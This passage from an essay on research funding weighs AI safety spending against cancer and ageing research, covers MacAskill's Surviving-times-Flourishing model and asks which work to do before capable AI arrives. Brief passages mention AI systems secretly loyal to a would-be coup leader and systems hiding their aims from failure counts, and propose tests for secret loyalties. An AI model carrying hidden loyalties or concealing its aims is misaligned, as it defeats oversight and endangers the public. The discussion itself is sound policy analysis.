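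### How far spending lowers the risk

Lashkari praised Jones for taking on an important problem despite the lack of data, but marked the effectiveness figure of 0.01 with two question marks. At the baseline optimum of 15.8%, the curve implies an effectiveness of 0.275, 27 times the cautious figure. Effectiveness is the weakest number in the calculation, because Jones has no measurement to support either value. In his August 2025 slides, he calls the argument "Incomplete so far" until someone answers "how effective is mitigation?"

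Newer models also tend to assume how much safety work reduces risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe and assumes that a 12-month pause would lower it to 40%. The same proportional cut in the underlying danger would lower a 10% risk to 3.8% and a 5% risk to 1.9%. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a year of safety research cuts the later danger to 36% of what it would have been, but quadrupling the share of effort that goes to safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead treats the productivity of safety research as unknown, which is the most honest of these approaches.

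These assumptions differ widely. In one model, a year of research removes well over half of the danger, while in Jones's, spending a whole year's GDP removes a quarter of it. His curve is also a poor guide to the budgets that funders consider, because he set it by guessing the effect of spending about $31 trillion. It implies that the first $10 billion would lower the risk by about 1 in 900,000. The real effect would be far larger if a few cheap ideas could make AI much safer, and it could be zero if nobody has such ideas.

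Researchers could measure effectiveness for ordinary failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that the chance of an accident is proportional to n^(−β), where n is the amount of safety-training data, by analogy with the way AI systems improve with more data. Under this assumption, 1% more data prevents about β% of accidents, so β plays the role of η. A developer could estimate β by training several copies of a system with different amounts of data and counting the failures. If doubling the data prevented 10% of them, β would be 0.15. But the same β might not apply to a system that hides its aims, since such a system would produce few visible failures to count.

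Forecasters could also estimate the risk under safety budgets of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. The experts in the Delphi study expected practical precautions to lower the risks a good deal, but nobody asked them what the precautions would cost. Past grants are a third source of evidence. Funders could check whether developers adopted the resulting methods and whether those methods still worked on the next generation of systems.

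Lashkari also doubts that anyone can separate safety spending from decisions about how much AI to develop, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. If a safety method delays a product, for example, the delay is one of the method's disadvantages. He notes that people will learn more about the danger over time, which is a reason to start with a budget large enough to show what the research can do and adjust it as results come in.

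### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a more modest argument that doesn't need Jones's curve. They propose a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They estimate that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the 10% of humanity used in most surveys.

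With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley use a low value of $7 million a life, which gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. They assume that the benefit comes only after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. The package is worth its cost even if we ignore the benefits to future generations and to everyone outside the United States.

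The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Their best guess is five times higher. The package would still break even at about 1 in 1,600, so the conclusion would hold if the 1 in 1,000 estimate were somewhat too high, but not if it were ten times too high.

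However, most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and the two authors allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the risk from AI this decade is 1%, which is close to what their estimates imply, the spending would have to eliminate about 1/650 of that risk to break even. This requirement is much easier to meet than the one for Jones's budgets, although according to his curve even the $10 billion would fall short.

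Shulman and Thornley think governments should rely on this kind of analysis rather than on the value of all future generations. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future people could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept them. If people are willing to pay something for the distant future, governments can add that amount to the benefits. At $5 a year per American, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, enough to build large refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

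### What longer and healthier lives are worth

The same method produces very large values for medicine. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, calculated that a permanent 1% reduction in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to current and future Americans, and a cure about $50 trillion. They valued a life at $6.3 million. Using Jones's value of $10 million per life, the 1% reduction would be worth about $740 billion.

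They also used the figure to show that an extra $100 billion for cancer research and treatment would be worthwhile if it had a one in five chance of cutting cancer deaths by 1%, even if it otherwise achieved nothing. But this counts only the value of the extra life, and new treatments can be expensive. Between 1970 and 2000, longer lives were worth $95 trillion to Americans, while the rise in medical spending equaled 36% of that. For women in the 1990s, Murphy and Topel estimate that the added spending exceeded the value of the extra years at every age except infancy, though they didn't count improvements in the quality of life.

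Slower ageing would be worth even more, because people would be healthier as well as live longer, and many diseases would be postponed at once. Someone who survives cancer at 75 may soon develop heart disease or dementia. *All's Well That Ages Well* (Ellison, Scott and Sinclair, 2021) and its published version, *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott et al., 2021), value a slowdown that adds one year to American life expectancy at $37.6 trillion, and one that adds ten years at $366.8 trillion. About four-fifths of each total goes to people already alive. A later study, *International gains to achieving healthy longevity* (Scott, Ashwin and colleagues), puts the benefit of one extra year at 4% to 5% of annual GDP across a range of countries.

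The dollar amounts depend heavily on the model's settings, as Ellison and colleagues acknowledge, although the ranking of treatments doesn't. They valued a life at $11.5 million and assumed that ageing slows immediately. An earlier study by Dana Goldman and colleagues valued 2.2 extra years of life at $7.1 trillion for people over 51. After adjusting for differences in method, Ellison and colleagues valued a similar gain at $21 trillion and attribute the remaining gap to Goldman's assumption that the improvement would be gradual.

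At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk that all 330 million Americans die is worth $33 trillion, which is close to the value of slowing ageing enough to add one year of life expectancy. The comparison is rough because the ageing figure includes people not yet born, but it shows that the value-of-life method doesn't automatically favour preventing catastrophe.

### Why neither total sets a budget

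Jones's rule for the cautious case works for cancer research as well. Suppose that spending 1% more on either problem reduces it by η%. The best total budget is then η multiplied by the value of removing the whole problem, if every further 1% is worth the same:

| Effectiveness η | Safety budget for a 1% extinction risk | Cancer budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $33 billion | $74 billion |
| 0.01 | $330 billion | $740 billion |
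| 0.1 | $3.3 trillion | $7.4 trillion |

If both kinds of research are equally effective, the cancer budget is more than twice the safety budget. The budgets would be equal at an extinction risk of 2.2%, and at 5% the safety budget would be more than twice the cancer budget. A tenfold difference in effectiveness would affect the budgets more than either of these changes in risk, and nobody knows η for safety research to within a factor of ten. Both columns also include all the money others would spend anyway.

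A funder with $1 billion therefore needs a different calculation. If a life is valued at $10 million, spending the $1 billion on safety research pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.3 million. Spending it on cancer research pays for itself if it has a 1 in 740 chance of permanently cutting deaths by 1%, provided that nobody else would ever have achieved the cut. If others would have achieved it a year later, the grant adds only one year of benefits, worth about $22 billion at 3% interest. The grant then needs a 1 in 22 chance of success, or a higher one if the treatment is expensive.

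The safety grant's target looks much easier to reach, but nobody could tell whether the grant had met it, so a funder could claim success for almost any project. The medical target is easier to judge because researchers can estimate how often similar projects succeed and how soon a competitor would reach it.

AI-based medical research also has to help with the stage that limits progress. If hospitals can test only 100 new cancer drugs a year and already have 300 promising candidates, an AI system that designs another 1,000 may not save any lives, even though a cure would be worth tens of trillions of dollars. The same system could be very valuable if it picked out the 100 candidates most likely to work. Safety research has a similar problem when developers don't use the methods researchers invent.

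The value of the next project also depends on which projects have already succeeded. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

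Progress against one disease often makes progress against others more valuable. Curing heart disease, for example, raises the value of a cancer cure because more people live long enough to need it. Murphy and Topel estimate that the fall in American death rates between 1970 and 2000 raised the value of further progress by 18%. The same reasoning applies to research on preventing catastrophe and research on slowing ageing. People who expect to live longer lose more in a catastrophe, and people who are less likely to die in one gain more from slower ageing, so success in either field is a reason to spend more on the other.

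## Preventing catastrophe or improving the futures in which humanity survives

Humanity could avoid every catastrophe and still have a far worse future than was possible. In *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argues that preventing this deserves roughly as much priority as preventing extinction. His argument assumes the impersonal view. A funder who accepted the argument would move some money from keeping people alive to questions such as who will control advanced AI and what rights digital minds should have.

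### Surviving times Flourishing

MacAskill's model has two factors. Surviving (S) is the chance that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. Flourishing (F) is how good the future would be, on average, if it does. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which he wrote with Philip Trammell, gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. "Best feasible" means a future so good that the chance of a better one is only 1 in 10,000. Since a catastrophe leaves almost nothing of value, nearly all the expected value comes from the futures in which humanity survives:

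EV ≈ S × F

MacAskill's illustrative numbers, which are close to his own views, are 0.8 for S (the chance of avoiding catastrophe) and 0.1 for F (the value of surviving futures relative to the best feasible one). Multiplying them gives an expected value of 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

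The example doesn't rely on optimism about survival. A 20% risk is what the worried group gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. What matters is whether S is higher than F. The first three rows below use Forethought's numbers, and the last shows how the comparison looks to someone who expects a catastrophe:

| S | F | Gain from ending all catastrophe | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Ratio |
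|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

### What one more percentage point is worth

No grant will end all catastrophe or perfect the future, so a funder needs to compare marginal gains. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, one more percentage point of Surviving adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, while one more point of Flourishing adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The second gain is eight times the first, so if a point of Surviving cost $1 billion, a point of Flourishing would be the better purchase at any price below $8 billion.

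The factor of eight is easy to misread. Because F starts at only 10%, raising Flourishing by one percentage point improves every surviving future by a tenth, whereas raising Surviving by one point from 80% makes survival only an eightieth more likely. There is no reason to think the two changes are equally hard to make, so it may be safer to compare proportional changes. Because the model multiplies its factors, making surviving futures 1% better is worth exactly as much as making survival 1% more likely (80.8% instead of 80%), whatever the starting value of F. A funder can make that comparison without knowing how good the best feasible future is.

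MacAskill and Trammell add that the futures safety work saves may be worse than average, since a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways too. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the futures that safety work saves have an average F of 1.9%. A percentage point of Surviving is then worth about a fifth of what it would be if those futures had the overall average F of 10%.

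This depends on where the danger comes from. If people would lose control of AI because governments and companies behave recklessly, the link to bad government is plausible. But if alignment is simply a hard technical problem, a well-run world could be in just as much danger. MacAskill and Trammell also give a reason for the opposite link. If a given amount of computing can yield far more intelligence than people now get from it, AI would be more dangerous, but the best futures would also be better.

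### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

An F of 10% sounds strange to anyone who thinks a good future mostly requires ending disease, poverty and war. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the future could fall far short of what was possible even in a "common-sense utopia", where a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, bargaining has replaced war, and nature has recovered.

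Most societies since the invention of farming have practised slavery, subjugated women or done something comparably bad, and often even the victims didn't see it as wrong. People today keep tens of billions of animals in misery every year. A rich and contented future society could make an equally serious mistake about digital minds. If people own these minds as they own software now, the minds might have much worse lives than they could have had. If digital minds instead get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they could soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster according to people who think there is something special about human values. Future people might also be wrong about what makes life good, for example by filling the world with bliss when knowledge and friendship matter too, or by pursuing knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters.

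Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several such factors, so that one bad mistake removes most of it. In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product of five factors averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future in the top 0.1% scores about 0.48. Dividing the average product by that score gives an F of about 6.5%, not far from MacAskill's illustrative figure.

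This result depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society that reasons well about digital minds may also reason well about animals and space. If all five factors always had the same value, their average product would be 1/6, and F would be about 17%. That is still low, but a point of Flourishing would be worth five times a point of Surviving instead of twelve. One useful implication for funders is that they should look for the factor in the worst state, because raising a factor from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the value of the whole future, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds an eighth.

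### Moral views that are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask which moral views would make a near-best future easy to reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect civilisation confined to our galaxy would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Other views put a ceiling on value. If such a view adds up good and bad things separately, a tiny share of suffering in a civilisation spread across the stars could spoil the total. The views that remain easy to satisfy subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. Oddly, these views imply that when vast amounts of good and bad almost cancel out, a slight shift in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one.

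These oddities arise in cases far from anything people have experienced, and the alternative is odd too. Moorhouse and MacAskill define value through gambles, so if F is 10%, an 11% chance of the best feasible future and an 89% chance of extinction is better than certain survival with whatever future follows. Most people would find that gamble appalling. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi report that people in their straw polls generally refused even a coin toss between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. They note that fear of death may explain some of this.

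A funder who is unsure which view is right has a further problem, because the views can recommend opposite strategies. *No Easy Eutopia* compares a cautious plan with a bold one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. Using the essay's illustrative values, and treating the near-best future and the dystopia as the best and worst feasible, the plans score as follows:

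| View of value | Cautious plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling on good, no floor on bad | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| A ceiling on good and a floor on bad | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| A ceiling on good only | 0.77 | −999 |

Philosophers don't agree on how to average these rows. Moorhouse and MacAskill tried several methods, and some favoured the cautious plan while another made the bold plan look far better. They draw no strong conclusion, and a funder shouldn't treat an F of 10% as established.

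### Viatopia and the record of utopias

People who set out to build an ideal society have often done terrible harm, and descriptions of ideal societies age badly. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill agrees, noting that many utopias since Plato's *Republic* look dystopian now, and he expects that our descendants would find ours abhorrent. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed "piecemeal engineering" instead, fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks that isn't enough for the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems would come at once and people would have to decide which to tackle first.

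His own proposal is viatopia, a state from which society can steer towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. A society in this state would have things that are useful whatever people want, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time.

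This answers much of the objection, since a funder can support viatopia without choosing an ideal. But the proposal isn't neutral, because somebody has to design the institutions in which better arguments are supposed to win. MacAskill also wants those institutions to be hard to overturn, which is itself a kind of lock-in. A reader of Forethought's newsletter proposed going further and keeping every answer provisional forever, but even that society would need some protection against a group that wanted to end the arrangement.

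Another difficulty is getting rivals to agree. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a January 2026 forum summary of MacAskill and Assadi's essay, thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world. Agreeing on values, or even on a procedure for choosing them, would be much harder. Safety research has an advantage here because people with opposed ideals can all support it.

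In a later essay, MacAskill proposes that each additional life of the same kind adds less value, so the best future contains great variety. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* (2026) criticizes this essay. The institute also prefers variety, but argues that no theorist can calculate which future is best. Following John Stuart Mill, it holds that people discover what is worth wanting through "experiments in living". Following Popper, it adds that nobody can know in advance what people will later learn.

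The criticism weakens the number 36 more than it weakens viatopia. MacAskill says we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. That fits Mill's argument for experiments, but it makes it hard to see how MacAskill could know that we will probably get less than a tenth of their value. One of the Cosmos Institute's readers replied that refusing to theorise isn't obviously better. That is fair, because a funder who declines to compare futures still chooses between grants. The proportional comparison helps here too, because people can judge that a world with free elections is better than the same world under a permanent dictator, and even guess by how much, without a theory of perfection.

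### The research this favours

MacAskill's programme in *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) starts with preventing extreme concentration of power. Advanced AI could let a small group seize a state without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, which coups have always needed. The group might give AI systems a hidden loyalty to one leader, or keep the most capable systems to itself. Researchers could develop tests for secret loyalties, and governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and train it to refuse to help with a coup.

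Related work concerns the character of AI systems. Much alignment research tries to make systems accept correction, but MacAskill also wants them to have good values of their own and be able to reflect on those values. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* lists work on AI character alongside AI rights and tools that help people reason and make collective decisions.

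MacAskill mostly recommends delaying decisions about space and the rights of digital minds, because people don't yet know what the right decisions are. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a company or country that claimed a large share first could outgrow everyone else without fighting. A new treaty could require international agreement before anyone claims resources outside the solar system. Laws could also expire after, say, 20 years unless legislators renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, is a precedent for temporary rules. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

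MacAskill expects many of these ideas to turn out misguided or even harmful once people study them. Some could conflict. Helping democracies stay ahead in AI might prevent a dictatorship from dominating the world, but it could also intensify an arms race. A commenter on *How to make the future better* worried that a decentralised, competitive world might derail progress in philosophy, which viatopia depends on.

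### Whether money can change Flourishing

MacAskill considers tractability the weakest part of his case and the reason he claims only rough equality with safety work. He and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving. If Flourishing has 36 times the scale and is 10 times as neglected, research on it would be the better investment unless it were at least 360 times less tractable. This large margin is uncertain because the scale ratio is a rough estimate, the neglectedness figure is a guess, and the relative tractability is unknown.

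MacAskill and Trammell argue that problems are rarely ten times more or less tractable than an ordinary problem. Suppose each doubling of resources solves a tenth of an ordinary problem. If another problem were ten times less tractable, people would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to solve a tenth of it. If it were ten times more tractable, one doubling would solve it completely. Few problems worth considering seem to be that hard or that easy.

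The argument rests on the assumption that extra effort always helps a little. This is reasonable for vaccine research but much less so for politics, where a campaign can achieve nothing or provoke a successful opposition. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge several related problems. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research without anybody's permission, while rules on AI rights or space need legislation and often a treaty. Some people would oppose giving rights to AI because they would lose something as a result. Work that takes years to build up may also come too late if artificial general intelligence arrives within about three years.

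The neglect of work on improving the futures in which humanity survives may itself be a warning sign. Most people badly want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, so researchers who demonstrate such a danger can hope to attract far more funding than they started with. Few people feel as strongly about how their distant descendants will use other galaxies. A small grant for work on that question might be the only one for years, which would make it either unusually valuable or futile.

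A single tractability figure for Flourishing is of little use because its sub-fields differ so much. Research on AI-assisted coups has identifiable threats, technical tests and politicians with a motive to listen, while deep-space governance has almost none of these. A funder could begin with small grants to test whether the work achieves anything, as MacAskill suggests, and judge each sub-field by the results.

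### When the two aims conflict or coincide

Bostrom once proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok: people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi's counterexample is a world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% less valuable for ever. Forethought splits the effect of an action x, compared with doing nothing, into two parts:

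change in value = (Sₓ − S)F + Sₓ(Fₓ − F)

The first part, from safety, is +0.01F, and the second, from the quality of the future, is −0.05F, so creating the government loses 4% of the value of a surviving future. It is still the right choice under maxipok. If the original risk were above 5%, the government would be worth creating despite its faults. Safety researchers face a similar choice whenever a proposal reduces risk by putting all advanced AI under one authority.

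A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objected that a case where a rule of thumb fails doesn't refute it, and that critics need to offer a better one. The same commenter suspected that most kinds of lock-in bad enough to worry about would remove over 90% of the future's value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. A permanent world dictatorship probably would count as one, so a funder could classify work to prevent it as either preventing catastrophe or improving the futures in which humanity survives. Much of the disagreement over that work is therefore about labels, and someone comparing budgets should avoid counting it twice.

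Alignment may also raise both factors. If aligned AI would help people discover what is good and achieve it, while misaligned AI would end everything, then solving alignment is most of what either aim requires. Suppose an alignment project raises S from 80% to 81% and F from 10% to 10.5%. The product S × F rises by about 0.005, five times the gain from the change in survival alone. MacAskill and Assadi's argument about dictators shows a limit to this benefit. A ruler with a perfectly obedient superintelligence could learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. Alignment improves the future only as far as the people in control want a good one, so the research on power is also necessary.

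### Futures worse than extinction

The model assumes that F is positive. If surviving futures were bad on average, raising the chance of survival would do harm. Even if F is positive, a small share of terrible futures can change the priorities. In a hypothetical example, nine in ten surviving futures are worth 0.15 and the tenth is worth −0.35, which gives the usual F of 0.1. Raising the value of the bad tenth to zero would add 0.028 to expected value, more than the 0.02 from preventing all catastrophes.

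MacAskill estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as heavily as happiness. If the bad futures in the example counted four times as heavily, F would fall to −0.005, and survival would no longer be worth promoting. He would generally put capturing the benefits first, because he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and he thinks the risk of astronomical suffering is hard to reduce. He is far from certain about this and says reducing that risk might be the top priority for people with other values.

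Farm animals can't choose to end their lives, and a digital mind might be unable to if its owner controlled the computer it ran on. These cases count against an objection from a commenter on *Against Maxipok*, who doubted that the future could contain huge numbers of lives not worth living, except where somebody creates suffering deliberately as a threat, because people who preferred death could end their lives. Research on the treatment of digital minds is a relatively safe choice for a funder who can't decide whether F is positive. It would improve the futures in which humanity survives whether or not F is positive, whereas the value of preventing extinction depends on whether it is.

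## What to research now and what to leave to more capable AI

Timing affects what research funding achieves, whether the funder wants to prevent catastrophe or to improve the futures in which humanity survives. If AI will soon do most research better and more cheaply than people can, a grant made today may only buy results that would have arrived a few years later anyway. Some people conclude that research on disease and clean energy can wait, and that making AI safe is the only urgent task. How right they are depends on when a project's benefits would arrive and whether later AI could do the same work.

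### What the prospect of AI does to a project's value

Suppose a project would have a treatment ready in 2034 that saves 10,000 lives a year, and that without the project the same treatment would arrive in 2054. The project brings it forward by 20 years and so saves 200,000 lives. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that AI delivers the treatment by 2039. Even then, patients get the treatment five years earlier because of the project, which saves 50,000 lives. The expected figure is

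0.5 × 50,000 + 0.5 × 200,000 = 125,000

The project loses only three-eighths of its value. Someone certain that AI would deliver the treatment in 2039 should still credit the project with saving 50,000 lives.

A slower project that pays off only from 2044 does worse. It would save 100,000 lives without AI, but none if patients have had AI's treatment since 2039. A 50% chance that AI provides the treatment by then therefore halves the project's expected value to 50,000 lives.

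Some work becomes more valuable. Imagine a network of hospitals that gets each new treatment of this size to patients two years sooner. If researchers would find one such treatment without AI and ten with it, the network saves 20,000 lives without AI and 200,000 with it. The table shows the expected number of lives saved for different chances that AI arrives in time:

| Project | No chance of AI | 50% chance | 90% chance |
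|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment ready in 2034 | 200,000 | 125,000 | 65,000 |
| Treatment ready in 2044 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Trial network | 20,000 | 110,000 | 182,000 |

A funder who expects nothing from AI should value the 2034 treatment ten times as much as the network. At a 50% chance the two are close in value, and at 90% the network is almost three times as valuable.

The relevant date is when AI's treatment reaches patients, which may be years after a sufficiently capable system exists. If that system existed in 2030 and testing, approval and distribution took six years, the treatment would arrive in 2036, and the 2034 project would still be worth 110,000 lives at a 50% chance. These delays preserve the value of research that is already well under way.

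Work loses the most value when its benefits come late and AI could repeat it quickly on a computer, as with searching through molecules for a promising drug. Work that later AI will need but can't speed up gains value. For example, a study that starts following 100,000 healthy people now will have ten years of blood samples and diagnoses in 2036, which no AI could go back and collect. Trial capacity and the clinics that deliver treatments also gain value, because every discovery has to pass through them.

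### Problems that can't be left

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) accepts that some work should wait for more capable AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if AI is about to transform drug discovery, more money for manual searches has "limited upside". They would also mostly leave nanotechnology until later, since it will probably arrive late enough for superintelligence to help, but they want a few people to build expertise in it.

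In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Their main reason is that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. To illustrate that pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Since people and institutions wouldn't speed up with the technology, the experience would be closer to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

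On this view, many decisions can't wait for more capable AI, even though discoveries often can. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and the superintelligence that arrived later would then belong to that group. Other opportunities to act also pass early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to reach major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last major treaty has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Negotiators need years to set up an institution, and politicians elected before superintelligence arrives may still be in office when it does.

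Agreements to share power have a deadline, because a country that knows it has won the race to superintelligence has no selfish reason to sign one. Before then, two countries that don't know which of them will win could both gain by promising the loser a share. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning everything and otherwise gets nothing, and it values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so that each extra slice matters less. The gamble is worth 0.2 to it, while a guaranteed 20% is worth 0.45. The winner might still break the promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible would be very hard.

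Work done now can also make AI useful sooner. Researchers can gather good data on a problem and define the questions precisely, so that a capable system can start on them at once. Governments can change their purchasing rules so that officials get new models quickly. In 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best public models. A few months' delay would matter a great deal if technology were moving ten times as fast as usual.

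MacAskill and Moorhouse add that we would lose little by doing much of this preparation, even if the intelligence explosion never comes. That is true of training officials or drafting a treaty, but less true of the trial network, which saves only a tenth as many lives as the 2034 treatment if AI falls short of expectations.

### The objection that waiting takes AI for granted

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that this way of setting priorities starts from a mistaken premise. In their view, it treats superintelligence as something that will happen to people and makes everything else fit around that forecast, when superintelligence is one policy outcome that people can promote or avoid. They ask what will happen if people count on AI to develop fusion power and it comes too late or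 isn't enough.

Delay does more damage in climate policy than a missed discovery does in most other fields. If governments put off cutting a billion tonnes of emissions a year for 15 years, they leave 15 billion tonnes in the air. Removing them would cost $750 billion even at the low price of $50 a tonne imagined earlier, and it would not restore what the extra warming had destroyed in the meantime. Countries that wait for fusion are betting that it will arrive, be cheap and be quick to build.

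The paper is unfair to MacAskill and Moorhouse, though. Loi and colleagues quote their description of a "tempting plan" to align superintelligence and then rely on it for everything else, along with their remark that this makes sense in many cases. They leave out the next words, "But not always", and quote the reasons that follow as part of a pessimistic story about misaligned AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse give those reasons for starting work on other problems now. The two sides agree on more than the paper's tone suggests. AlgorithmWatch wants stronger democratic institutions before AI becomes more powerful, and so do MacAskill and Moorhouse, who also say they can't be sure an intelligence explosion will happen this century.

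Loi and colleagues also object to false precision. A 50% chance that AI delivers a treatment by 2039 is somebody's judgement rather than a measurement, and multiplying it by 200,000 lives doesn't change that. But a funder who cancels the treatment project because AI is coming relies on a much more extreme judgement. In this case the calculation guards against overconfidence, because it shows that the project is still worth at least 50,000 lives at any probability, as long as AI's version doesn't arrive before 2039.

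Their remaining complaint is that such calculations leave out rights and dignity because these are hard to count. Someone who dies in 2035 gains nothing from a cure in 2039. The arithmetic includes that person as one life among many, but a funder who thinks sick people have a claim to help now would give the early project more weight than the table does.

### Protective technologies before dangerous ones

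The order in which technologies arrive also matters, because one invention can reduce the danger of another. Sandbrink and colleagues proposed making this a principle of research policy in *Differential technology development* (2022). They point out that efforts at responsible innovation have mostly tried to improve one technology at a time, while climate policy has also advanced low-emission technologies that replace more harmful ones. They want governments and other funders to do the same for other risks, by changing which technologies arrive first.

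The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a tool for designing dangerous viruses will arrive in year D and a defence against them in year P, and that each year without the defence carries a chance h of a disaster that the defence would have stopped. If h is small, the total risk is roughly

h × (P − D)

If h is 2%, the tool arrives in 2030 and the defence arrives in 2036, the risk is about 12%. Getting the defence two years earlier or the tool two years later cuts the risk to 8%. Speeding up all of biology by two years leaves it at 12%.

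A funder can use this to judge research with mixed effects. If a new laboratory method would bring the defence forward by three years and the dangerous tool by one, the exposed period would shrink from six years to four, and the method would be worth having on this measure. If the effects were reversed, the period would grow to eight years. The judgement depends on how far the work moves each date, which a label such as "defensive" doesn't show.

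In practice, someone has to predict what a technology will do and be able to change how soon it arrives, and both are hard. Refusing to fund a dangerous tool delays it only if nobody else funds it. Funding a neglected defence is more reliable, which is a reason to put more effort into speeding up defences than into delaying dangerous technologies. A vaccine that exists only in a laboratory protects nobody, so the defence date has to be the date when people start using the defence.

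### When one result serves both sides

The problem is especially hard in cryptography, because research that shows a code is weak also shows how to attack it. In November 2026 an internal Claude model produced results about lattice cryptography, which uses math problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Designers chose these problems because they hoped even large quantum computers couldn't solve them, and American standards for protecting data against quantum computers rely on them.

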